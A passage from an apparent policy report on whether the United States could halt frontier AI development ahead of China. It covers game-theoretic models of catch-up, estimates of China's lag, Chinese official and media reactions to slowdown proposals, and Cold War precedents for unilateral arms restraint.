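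Retaliation is another problem. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, and they could hardly cut off American companies without risking that protection. Acting together would spread the risk, but it probably wouldn't be enough to persuade a superpower to join. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea produce a little over a quarter of world output. In the example above, a country outside their coalition could lose almost 3 points in trade, and membership is worth another 3. A superpower that would lose 20 points by giving up superintelligence would stay out, even if that meant losing all its trade, worth 10 points.

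Middle powers have a better chance of influencing a superpower that is already close to agreeing. They could host inspectors or hold chips in escrow, as Patell and Guest suggested. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement as a way to make leaving the treaty harder. Few middle powers qualify, because a host would have to be independent enough for both superpowers to believe it would act, and strong enough not to give the chips back under pressure.

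They could also prepare the parts of a treaty that don't require a superpower's consent, by training inspectors and agreeing on common rules for reporting chips. Some could bargain for influence in return. The draft puts the United States and China in charge of an Executive Council, but it allows for adding other states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, for example, could offer to extend its export controls to every country outside the treaty if it gets a seat and Washington and Beijing sign first. It would keep its leverage until both had committed, but it couldn't claim to have led by example.

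## Whether a rival gains or loses when the leader stops

How much China would gain from an American halt depends on where China's progress comes from. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and research, and they would have less and less to learn from if American developers stopped. A halt might therefore slow China too. Critics of halting first tend to assume that China would keep its present speed, so a seven-month American lead would last seven months. If China slowed, its position without a treaty would improve by less than these critics expect.

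### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a follower that progresses in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points of capability per month. Diffusion, meaning everything it picks up from the leader, closes a fraction δ of its gap with the leader each month. When the gap is *G* points, the follower gains *a* + δ*G* points per month.

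Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Diffusion weakens as it does, because there is less left to copy, and by the end the follower has only its own research. If *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt, the gap *t* months later is (*G* + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, *T*:

*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and closes 13.3% of the gap each month by diffusion. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, so it is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader halts, the follower is still 31 points behind after six months and catches up about 12 months after the halt. By then it is gaining only 3.4 points a month.

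The ratio of catch-up time to lead depends only on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion when the leader halts.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Time to close a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 40% | 7.7 months |
| 60% | 9.2 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The estimate that a six-month lead would last 12 months is an informed opinion, which Gan took as a starting point. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up after a halt. Gan worked backwards to find how much diffusion those guesses imply. For the one-year estimate to be right, diffusion would have to account for about 80% of China's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months and 58% if it is eight.

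The formula also assumes that the follower doesn't change its behaviour. Chinese companies that had run out of things to copy might put more people and chips into original research. If that doubled *a* in the example, they would catch up in about eight months.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader that slows instead of stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader advances at *v* points a month and the follower's own research advances at *a*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*)/δ. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. In the example, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its normal speed without being overtaken.

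The earlier calculation for Amodei's plan, in which China caught up after 14 months with a United States moving at half speed, held China's speed fixed. With diffusion, the gap would instead shrink from 100 points to about 37 and stay there. But the United States would have less room for a full halt later, since China could close a 37-point gap in under seven months.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and AI gets better at AI research. The leader can then stay ahead by spending only about 0.86% of its computing power on making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, it loses the lead after about 20 months. A leader spending close to the minimum has almost no time to react if the follower is faster than expected.

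### What a one-year halt does to the risk

The full model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader moving at full speed takes 18 months to get through this period and has a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Gan also took these numbers from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them "for the sake of example".

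If the United States and China both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the United States, which leads, pauses alone for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. China's participation therefore hardly changes the risk in the first year, which supports the case for the United States pausing without waiting for a treaty. A treaty matters more after that, because the United States can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

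These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI to intervene against the other country's project. If each project instead stays dangerous until it is finished, the risk is 99% when both race, 94% after the leader's one-year pause, and 79% after the two-year joint pause. The leader can make its own AI safer by waiting, but China's less careful project still has to go through the same dangerous period.

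An AI that could shut down another country's project would also let its owner dominate that country. This is the "trampling" that Patell and Guest want the United States to promise never to do. The favourable figures for a unilateral pause therefore depend on a capability that China has good reason to fear.

Sharing safety research would help even without such a power. In the version where both projects run to the end, the risk after a one-year American pause falls from 94% to 62% if China's own safety research is as productive as America's. It falls to 47% if China instead adopts half of what the Americans learn. A leader that stops first could publish its safety work whether or not China reciprocates.

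### Domestic rules that make the world less safe

In this model, some ways of slowing down are worse than racing. One rule caps the risk that companies may run each month, and another lets them use only older models to help with AI research. Without China in the model, the first rule reduces the risk from American development from 75% to 65%, and the second reduces it to 68%. With China racing, they raise the global risk from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively, even assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

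Both rules slow development most towards the end, when the systems are most capable and most dangerous. China draws close at that stage, so two highly dangerous projects run side by side. Limits on how companies use their computing power spread the delay more evenly. If companies may use 5% of it to improve capabilities and must use 25% for safety, with the rest going to customers, the global risk is 41%.

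The AI Futures Project had recommended nearly the opposite. It considered a cap on risk ideal because such a cap slows development late, when smarter AI systems can help most with safety research. That advice is probably better suited to a treaty, under which China would also slow down, than to a country acting alone.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

During a joint pause, the gap in capabilities stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to pass the leader. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it restarts after two years, it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a restart and respond.

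Gan models how long an agreement could last by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep it, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. A country that waits while the other races gets 0.6. Cheating has no higher expected payoff than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. The monitoring needed to reach 32% costs more as the time to detect cheating shrinks. It costs each country 0.86 at the start and would cost 1.80 at month 24. Each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so they stop being willing to pay for monitoring at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up.

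| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The example also treats a country as having lost its strategic position once its rival passes it, although in the full model the leader would restart and still finish first. The payoffs also imply a much safer race than the 80% figure does. If the game uses the 80% risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so for the first six months it can't credibly threaten to answer cheating. The agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

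Gan does not apply this clock to a leader that halts before signing, but the numbers imply that each month such a leader waits alone uses up one of its 12. After about five months, it would have less than the 6.9 months that the agreement needs, and a treaty that would have worked on the first day would no longer hold. With monitoring at half the cost, it could wait about eight and a half months. A leader that wants its halt to lead to a treaty should therefore negotiate the terms of monitoring before it halts, or at least soon after.

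### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Gan's agreement game has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so neither country would pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the payoffs depend on how bad each country thinks a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

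Each of two countries either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but lowers its chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs everyone *C*. Let *P* be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1

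where *B* measures how much racing improves the odds. It is 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ at 0.1, *B* is 1.5. If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, each should match a pause when it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the other races, it has to put *C* at 8.9 or more.

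The paper's formulas give these thresholds for *C* when one country is ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses if leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to stop alone, because it will probably win anyway. It also makes the follower less willing to match a pause, because a follower that pauses will probably lose. Suppose both countries put *C* at 3. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, it would pause only if the follower did, and the follower would match a pause. Roussel and colleagues call this the Trust world. It is the assurance game again, and the leader could solve it by visibly stopping first. If the leader's chance is 88%, it would pause and the follower would race, which they call Subversion. In their two other worlds, both countries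 race or both pause.

The leader can make the follower more willing to match a pause by offering it more if it loses. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the follower in the last row matches a pause once *C* reaches 2.2. A pause combined with a believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore persuade a follower that wouldn't match a pause alone.

A "pause" in this model is milder than a halt, since someone still wins the race when both countries pause. The model also leaves out diffusion and lets each country choose only once. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now but argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. Apart from the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China signed, their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and policies of the United States and its allies. It reveals little about how Beijing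 would value *C*.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China months behind the United States but differ on how many. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier.

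Score comparisons make the gap between US and Chinese AI look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, supposedly a record low. By October the gap was about 3%, again "the lowest on record", according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. These figures plainly use different scales, and none of them shows how long China would need to close the gap.

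Even converting one index into months is difficult. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight index points between January and May, which Epoch AI counted as four months. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would be nearly seven months. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it or a fitted trend.

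The outlook also changed quickly this autumn. In mid-September, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China appeared to be erasing the American lead, and quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". By late November, after Washington had restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres and American companies had cracked down on distillation, Chinese models were reportedly being delayed. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was one of them. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

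The American advantage in computing power is larger. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, put it at ten to one and equated that with one or two years of progress. It cited a projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if no chips were smuggled into China, and ten times as much if they were. Large-scale legal sales of advanced chips to China would cut the advantage to about two to one. Anthropic also describes the lead as substantial, though it has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips.

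If China's computing power alone would put its models one or two years behind, something else has narrowed the gap to four to nine months. Most of that difference is more likely due to copying, as Gan's model assumes, than to better Chinese engineering. Engineering could explain part of it, but the essay found no strong evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently.

### Could the United States simply slow down by itself?

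Some people conclude that Washington doesn't need a treaty to slow AI worldwide. *America First*, a Substack essay, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. It argues, while calling the idea speculation, that if Chinese companies mainly follow American ones, slowing American models might slow everyone, much sooner than global negotiations could.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, and Reuters thought this practice, called distillation, could undercut the chip controls. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of China's progress it accounts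 for.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that nobody else can build a frontier model. Nobody else had built one by the end of 2025, but a country that is months behind and relies partly on its own research would eventually do so if the leader stopped. GLM-5.2 has already topped one global ranking for agentic coding, or programming that AI does by itself (ChinaTechNews). *America First* acknowledges that American companies have adopted techniques pioneered in China. China also has dozens of strong developers, compared with America's three leading ones (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*), so its progress doesn't depend on any one of them.

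*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally. That would preserve the American lead and give Chinese companies less to distil. But the most capable systems would still exist inside American companies, and stolen research or model weights could still reach China.

The AI Futures Project makes a better case for slowing down first. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. The project adds that Washington could speed up again if China were about to take over. But by then both countries would have highly capable systems and neither would be far ahead, which is the situation that made some domestic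 rules so dangerous in Gan's model.

Policies that widen the American lead allow a halt to last longer before China catches up. In the full model, halving diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time by 2.9 months, and cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. But effective measures against copying would also weaken the argument in *America First*, because an American halt slows China less if China learns less from American models.

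### Evidence that would settle the argument

*America First* asks for a measure of how much of each foreign model is "downstream" of public American ones. Researchers could estimate this roughly from existing data. In Gan's model, the follower's monthly progress is *a* + δ*G*, where *G* is the size of the gap, so Chinese models should have improved faster when they were 14 months behind than when four months behind. Plotting their progress against the gap would give δ as the slope and *a* as the intercept. A flat line would support the critics, because it would mean China advances at the same speed however much there is to copy. But there are few major releases to plot, and chip controls changed over the same period.

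This autumn's restrictions offer another test, but they combine two effects. The distillation crackdown reduces δ, while losing access to foreign data centres reduces *a*. Moonshot expects the six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a slowdown would show how much Chinese research depends on American chips, which matters to a leader that plans to halt and keep its export controls, but it would reveal less about copying. Comparing developers that rented chips abroad with those that trained at home could help separate the two effects.

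American companies could run a cleaner experiment by keeping a new model entirely private for several months and checking whether Chinese progress slowed in the skills where the model had improved. The export controls on Mythos and Fable came close to this, but they lasted only weeks.

Such data cannot show whether the first country to finish would end the danger from the other. Assuming that it would is alone enough to lower the risk after a one-year American pause from 94% to 29%, so a government relying on the 29% figure would need to explain how it expects to stop a Chinese project that is still running.

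## How rivals interpret a leader's restraint

A rival's chips and research determine how fast it could catch up with a leader that stopped, but whether it tries depends partly on why it thinks the leader stopped. If the leader seems to have run short of money, nerve or public support, the rival might see a weakness to exploit. It might instead see goodwill to return. Or it might suspect that the leader wants everyone to stop now to preserve its lead.

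Governments start with strong beliefs about each other, and these can determine how they interpret a concession. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the follower weighed each new piece of evidence as a good statistician would.

### Two theories of a hostile rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how countries end up in conflict. In the deterrence model, which is based on the 1930s, an ambitious state tests its opponents, and if they give way on one issue, it expects them to give way on the next. In the spiral model, which is based on 1914, each state arms out of fear and assumes the others know it only wants to defend itself. When they arm in response, it concludes that they are aggressive.

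| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the rival | Ambition | Fear |
| How it reads a concession | As weakness | As reassurance, if it believes it |
| What it does next | Demands more or speeds up | Relaxes and may reciprocate |
| How it responds to firmness | Backs off | Arms faster |

Jervis thought that neither the deterrence model nor the spiral model was right in general, and that the correct policy depended on what the rival wanted. A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs behaves much as the deterrence model predicts, and a rival with assurance payoffs behaves much as the spiral model predicts.

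The rival's behaviour may not reveal which model applies. Suppose the United States halts and China is still building three months later. China could be taking advantage of the halt, as the deterrence model predicts, or it could be building because it doesn't yet trust the halt, as the spiral model predicts. The models' predictions differ only later, when a frightened rival should slow down as evidence of the halt accumulates and an ambitious one should not. A leader that may be overtaken in a year can't wait long for that difference to appear.

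Jervis also found that governments overestimate their own influence. They tend to credit their own pressure when a rival does something they like. A Chinese official who thought this way could see an American halt as the result of Chinese competition and conclude that China should compete harder.

A rival may also decide that the leader has conceded nothing, as Soviet officials seem to have done when Nixon renounced biological weapons. It may reach the same conclusion if it suspects that the leader is using restraint to preserve its lead. A rival that thinks the leader has given nothing up sees no weakness to exploit and no favour to return.

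### Judging an offer by who makes it

Some of this suspicion comes from who makes a proposal, whatever its terms. *The "Reactive Devaluation" Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (1990) describes a survey in which Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers, changing only its supposed source. The table shows the share of people who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States.

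| Supposed source of the plan | Even-handed or good for the US |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

The 46-point gap could be rational, since people who know little about missiles may sensibly assume that an adversary proposes what suits it. But Ross and his colleagues found a similar effect among Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The students seemed to value a compromise less because the university was ready to offer it. They compared two compromises, selling some shares at once or setting a deadline for selling them all. When they heard that Stanford was about to adopt the deadline, 85% thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession, but only 40% did when they heard that it was about to adopt the partial sale.

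In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan from their own government less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it.

These results suggest that Washington should expect rivals to undervalue any AI proposal it makes, and that the same terms might be better received if they came from a third country or a panel of scientists. The results apply less directly to a halt that has already begun, because the pedestrians had only a name and a summary to judge by, while a government can check whether data centres are idle.

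### Does backing down ruin a reputation?

Critics of unilateral restraint worry that a country that gives way once will seem to lack resolve afterwards. Experiments suggest that observers do remember such behavior. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, 2011), volunteers played a game in which a defender faces a series of possible challengers and can pay to fight each one. Defenders generally built reputations by fighting and benefited from doing so.

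Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) asked in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a country or to its leader. Their survey experiments found a large effect for the country and a moderate one for the leader, and the leader's effect was larger when the leader had more control over policy. If an American president gave way, the next president would therefore inherit some of the damage to the country's reputation.

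Past behaviour is only one of the things observers consider. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo showed Americans pairs of countries in a dispute, varied many of the countries' features at once and asked which country was more likely to stand firm. Military capabilities, the stakes, current signals and past actions all mattered a good deal. A country that stops training new models but keeps most of the world's AI chips would still look capable of restarting.

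In most of these experiments, backing down means yielding to a challenger. A halt that a government adopts for its own safety, before anyone demands it, is somewhat different. But the difference is smaller for a government that has promised to win. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", so an American halt soon afterwards would look more like a retreat than it would under a president who had always called the race dangerous.

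For *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments in China and the United States and found that both publics were prone to the kind of reasoning that drives Jervis's spiral. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view sometimes made matters worse, so more empathy would not reliably solve the problem.

### What the Chinese government said

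The September 2026 calls for an AI slowdown are the closest thing to a direct test. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with it. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

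It is unclear from the original exchange what Guo was rejecting. According to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Reuters asked about both the slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In Chinese, Guo objected to spreading "threat narratives", which fits the claim about China at least as well as the warnings about AI.

Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and its answer on September 15 was milder. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. He said that China had noted the remarks, took AI's risks seriously and wanted safeguards strengthened promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main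 channel.

Other officials were clearer about China's own priorities. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) describes an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published the same month. The essay lists six kinds of AI risk, beginning with threats to political security such as faked videos of senior leaders. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown. SCSP, an American think tank that focuses on competition with China, concludes that Chinese officials mainly weigh speed against political control, while Americans weigh it against model safety. It finds that the Chinese researchers who worry about losing control of AI have much less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

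The goodwill reading requires a government to believe that its rival stopped out of fear of superintelligence, which it can do only if it finds that fear plausible. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching human-level AI, and that China's political leaders do not. Leaders who doubt the danger will look for another motive, and containment is an obvious one.

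### What state media and scholars said

The harshest language came from the state-run newspaper Global Times, whose editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). But even this editorial did not dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, since it argued that shutting China out would increase it.

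Experts quoted in the newspaper gave several versions of the lock-in reading:

- Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and access to models.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open models.
- Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages.
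- Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that Chinese progress had made American companies nervous. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

Xiang and Xiao spoke to the Global Times for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and Qi quotes Ma. Xin's warning appears in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xin also criticised Washington for letting its fear of China push safety aside, so Xin probably does not object to all American restraint.

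Ma credits Chinese competition for the American change of mind, as Jervis would have expected. Ma also assumes that no slowdown would happen. If that is right, the export controls were the only part of Amodei's plan that China had to worry about.

The Global Times chose whom to quote, so its experts are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. Their suspicion also predates the slowdown calls. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of urging Washington to slow China down. By September, Anthropic was badly placed to propose mutual restraint to a Chinese audience.

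But bias doesn't explain all of the suspicion. Amodei wrote that his measures against China "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", and Anthropic has argued that democracies should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Chinese readers who saw an attempt to preserve an American advantage were right. Some Americans similarly suspected Anthropic of seeking an advantage for itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in the company.

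Opposition to slowing down has since become more explicit. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that particular worries should not justify restrictions. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology. Gao is an adviser and was not announcing policy, but he rejected the slowdown itself, which Guo had avoided.

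### What American critics expected Beijing to do

American opponents of a slowdown expected Beijing to welcome it. Trump called the campaign against AI a sick conspiracy and said that only China was pleased with it. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that a country could win the race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open models. Leavy cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, one of the Chinese models.

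Beijing's public reaction doesn't fit this prediction very well. A government that saw a chance to overtake its rival would have good reason to praise the rival's caution and keep quiet about its own plans, but Chinese state media attacked the proposal. The prediction was mostly about who would gain, though, and China could gain from a slower America while resenting the chip controls that came with the proposal. It could also criticise the proposal in public while preparing to exploit it in private.

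Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. They might see an American pause for safety research as someone else doing the difficult work for them, rather than as a sign of weakness or goodwill.

The reactions in this debate were to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown no larger than the American lead, which the president had already dismissed. They are good evidence of how China receives a proposal to slow down together while the United States protects its lead. Because nobody was responding to an actual halt, they are much weaker evidence of what China would do if American companies stopped and the lead began to shrink.

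### Slowing down while tightening chip controls

 

Two days after the essay appeared, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how China was supposed to cooperate on safety while Washington restricted its access to the most advanced computing power. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, also report her view that each country wants to keep the other from controlling a technology it depends on.

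How much chip controls should count against a leader depends on how much more likely a government is to use them if it wants to lock in its lead than if it wants mutual restraint. Suppose the United States slows its AI development, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington wants mutual restraint or wants to lock in its lead. Beijing expects 80% of governments that want to lock in a lead to tighten chip controls as they slow, and 20% of those that want mutual restraint to do the same. If Washington tightens the controls, Beijing's estimate of the probability that it wants mutual restraint falls from 50% to 20%.

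But a sincere government might also tighten them, to avoid being overtaken while it waits. If 60% of sincere governments would do so, the estimate falls only to 43%. Controls that were in place long before the slowdown are even weaker evidence, because either kind of government would probably have kept them.

An offer to relax the controls could do more. If half of sincere governments and only a tenth of insincere ones would credibly offer to ease them in return for a matching halt, the offer raises Beijing's estimate that the government is sincere from 50% to 83%. That is above the two thirds that a follower with the assurance payoffs needs before it holds back.

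Chip controls help the leader stay ahead for longer after a halt and preserve its bargaining power, but tightening them makes the halt look like part of a campaign against its rival. Offering to trade the controls away reduces this problem, as long as the rival believes the offer.

The idea that a leader's restraint is meant to lock in its lead is least plausible when the leader halts alone, which is the step critics fear most. Such a halt leaves the rival free to catch up, so the rival would have to suspect secret development to see it as lock-in. The idea fits a joint freeze at today's levels much better, because a freeze would keep the United States ahead for as long as it lasted.

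### If China halted first

Washington would probably be suspicious of a Chinese halt too. Because China is behind, Americans would be more likely to conclude that it had run out of chips than that it was trying to preserve a lead.

Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that Chinese developers are too short of chips to keep going at full speed. They expect the Chinese government to announce a halt 50% of the time if there is a shortage, to present a forced slowdown as a choice, and 10% of the time if there isn't. If China then announced a halt, they would raise their estimate of the chance of a shortage to 88%. They would credit the export controls and want to keep them. The reported delays to Chinese models this autumn make that conclusion easier to reach.

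In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Ole Holsti's *The Belief System and National Images* (1962) found that Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet behaviour to Soviet weakness, so such behaviour did little to improve his opinion of Soviet intentions.

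American officials might also suspect a trick to slow American companies while Chinese research continued in secret. Castillo and Chan report that, days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Qi that Americans always expect others to treat them as they would treat others. Chinese commentators who assume that American companies would never really slow down are open to the same criticism.

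### Which features should change a rival's mind

A leader can't choose its rival's beliefs, but it can choose a form of restraint that fits some explanations better than others.

| Feature of the restraint | More plausible | Less plausible |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stops profitable work it could afford to continue | Goodwill | Weakness |
| Inspectors can confirm that the work has stopped | Goodwill | Lock-in through secret work |
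| The leader asks its rival to stop while still behind | Lock-in | Goodwill |
| The leader accepts a common ceiling that its rival can reach | Goodwill | Lock-in |
| The leader tightens chip controls at the same time | Lock-in | Weakness |

A leader's sacrifice helps in bargaining only if it seems voluntary. A leader that halts development after investors have fled or voters have revolted may give up just as much, but a rival could reasonably think it had no alternative. A government that stops when its companies are thriving is therefore harder to dismiss as weak than one that stops after a disaster.

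Visibility also has a drawback, because inspections that could prove a halt is real would let an ambitious rival learn exactly how much time it has. Symmetry is probably the most useful feature for answering the Chinese objections of September, because Xin and others complained about rules that preserve the existing ranking. Beijing's apparent demand that American rules bind American companies first also suggests that symmetry would help.

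These judgements rest mostly on theory and on experiments about other subjects. Researchers could test them by surveying Chinese officials and AI specialists, or people close to them, about a hypothetical American halt, randomly varying its cost, inspections, terms and chip controls. A matching American survey would ask about a Chinese halt. The surveys would not reveal what Xi or Trump would conclude, but they could show whether offering to lift the chip controls changes as many minds as the example above assumes.

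## What past unilateral arms restraint and bargaining chips achieved

Surveys can only measure opinions about a hypothetical halt, but Cold War governments made real decisions of this kind. Sometimes a superpower stopped a weapons activity before its rival had agreed to anything. At other times it built a weapon partly as a bargaining chip to trade away. Supporters of halting first tend to cite the acts of restraint, and critics tend to cite the bargaining chips.

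### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an unusually intense test series, and it reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with a series it had already planned. President Eisenhower enlarged that series in case a pause followed, held it, and then agreed to stop testing on October 31. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes both sides rushing to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested 17 devices in September and October and two more in early November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook.

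Under the testing moratorium, each government kept all its weapons but gave up the chance to improve them. That makes it the closest precedent for an AI halt, which would leave existing models in use. American officials disagreed about who lost more. The Pentagon saw a military disadvantage, while Eisenhower's science adviser thought a pause would preserve the American lead. McDonnell agrees with the adviser and finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed the idea. One reason, State Department analysts suggested at the time, was that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much itself. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces the letter containing this suggestion.

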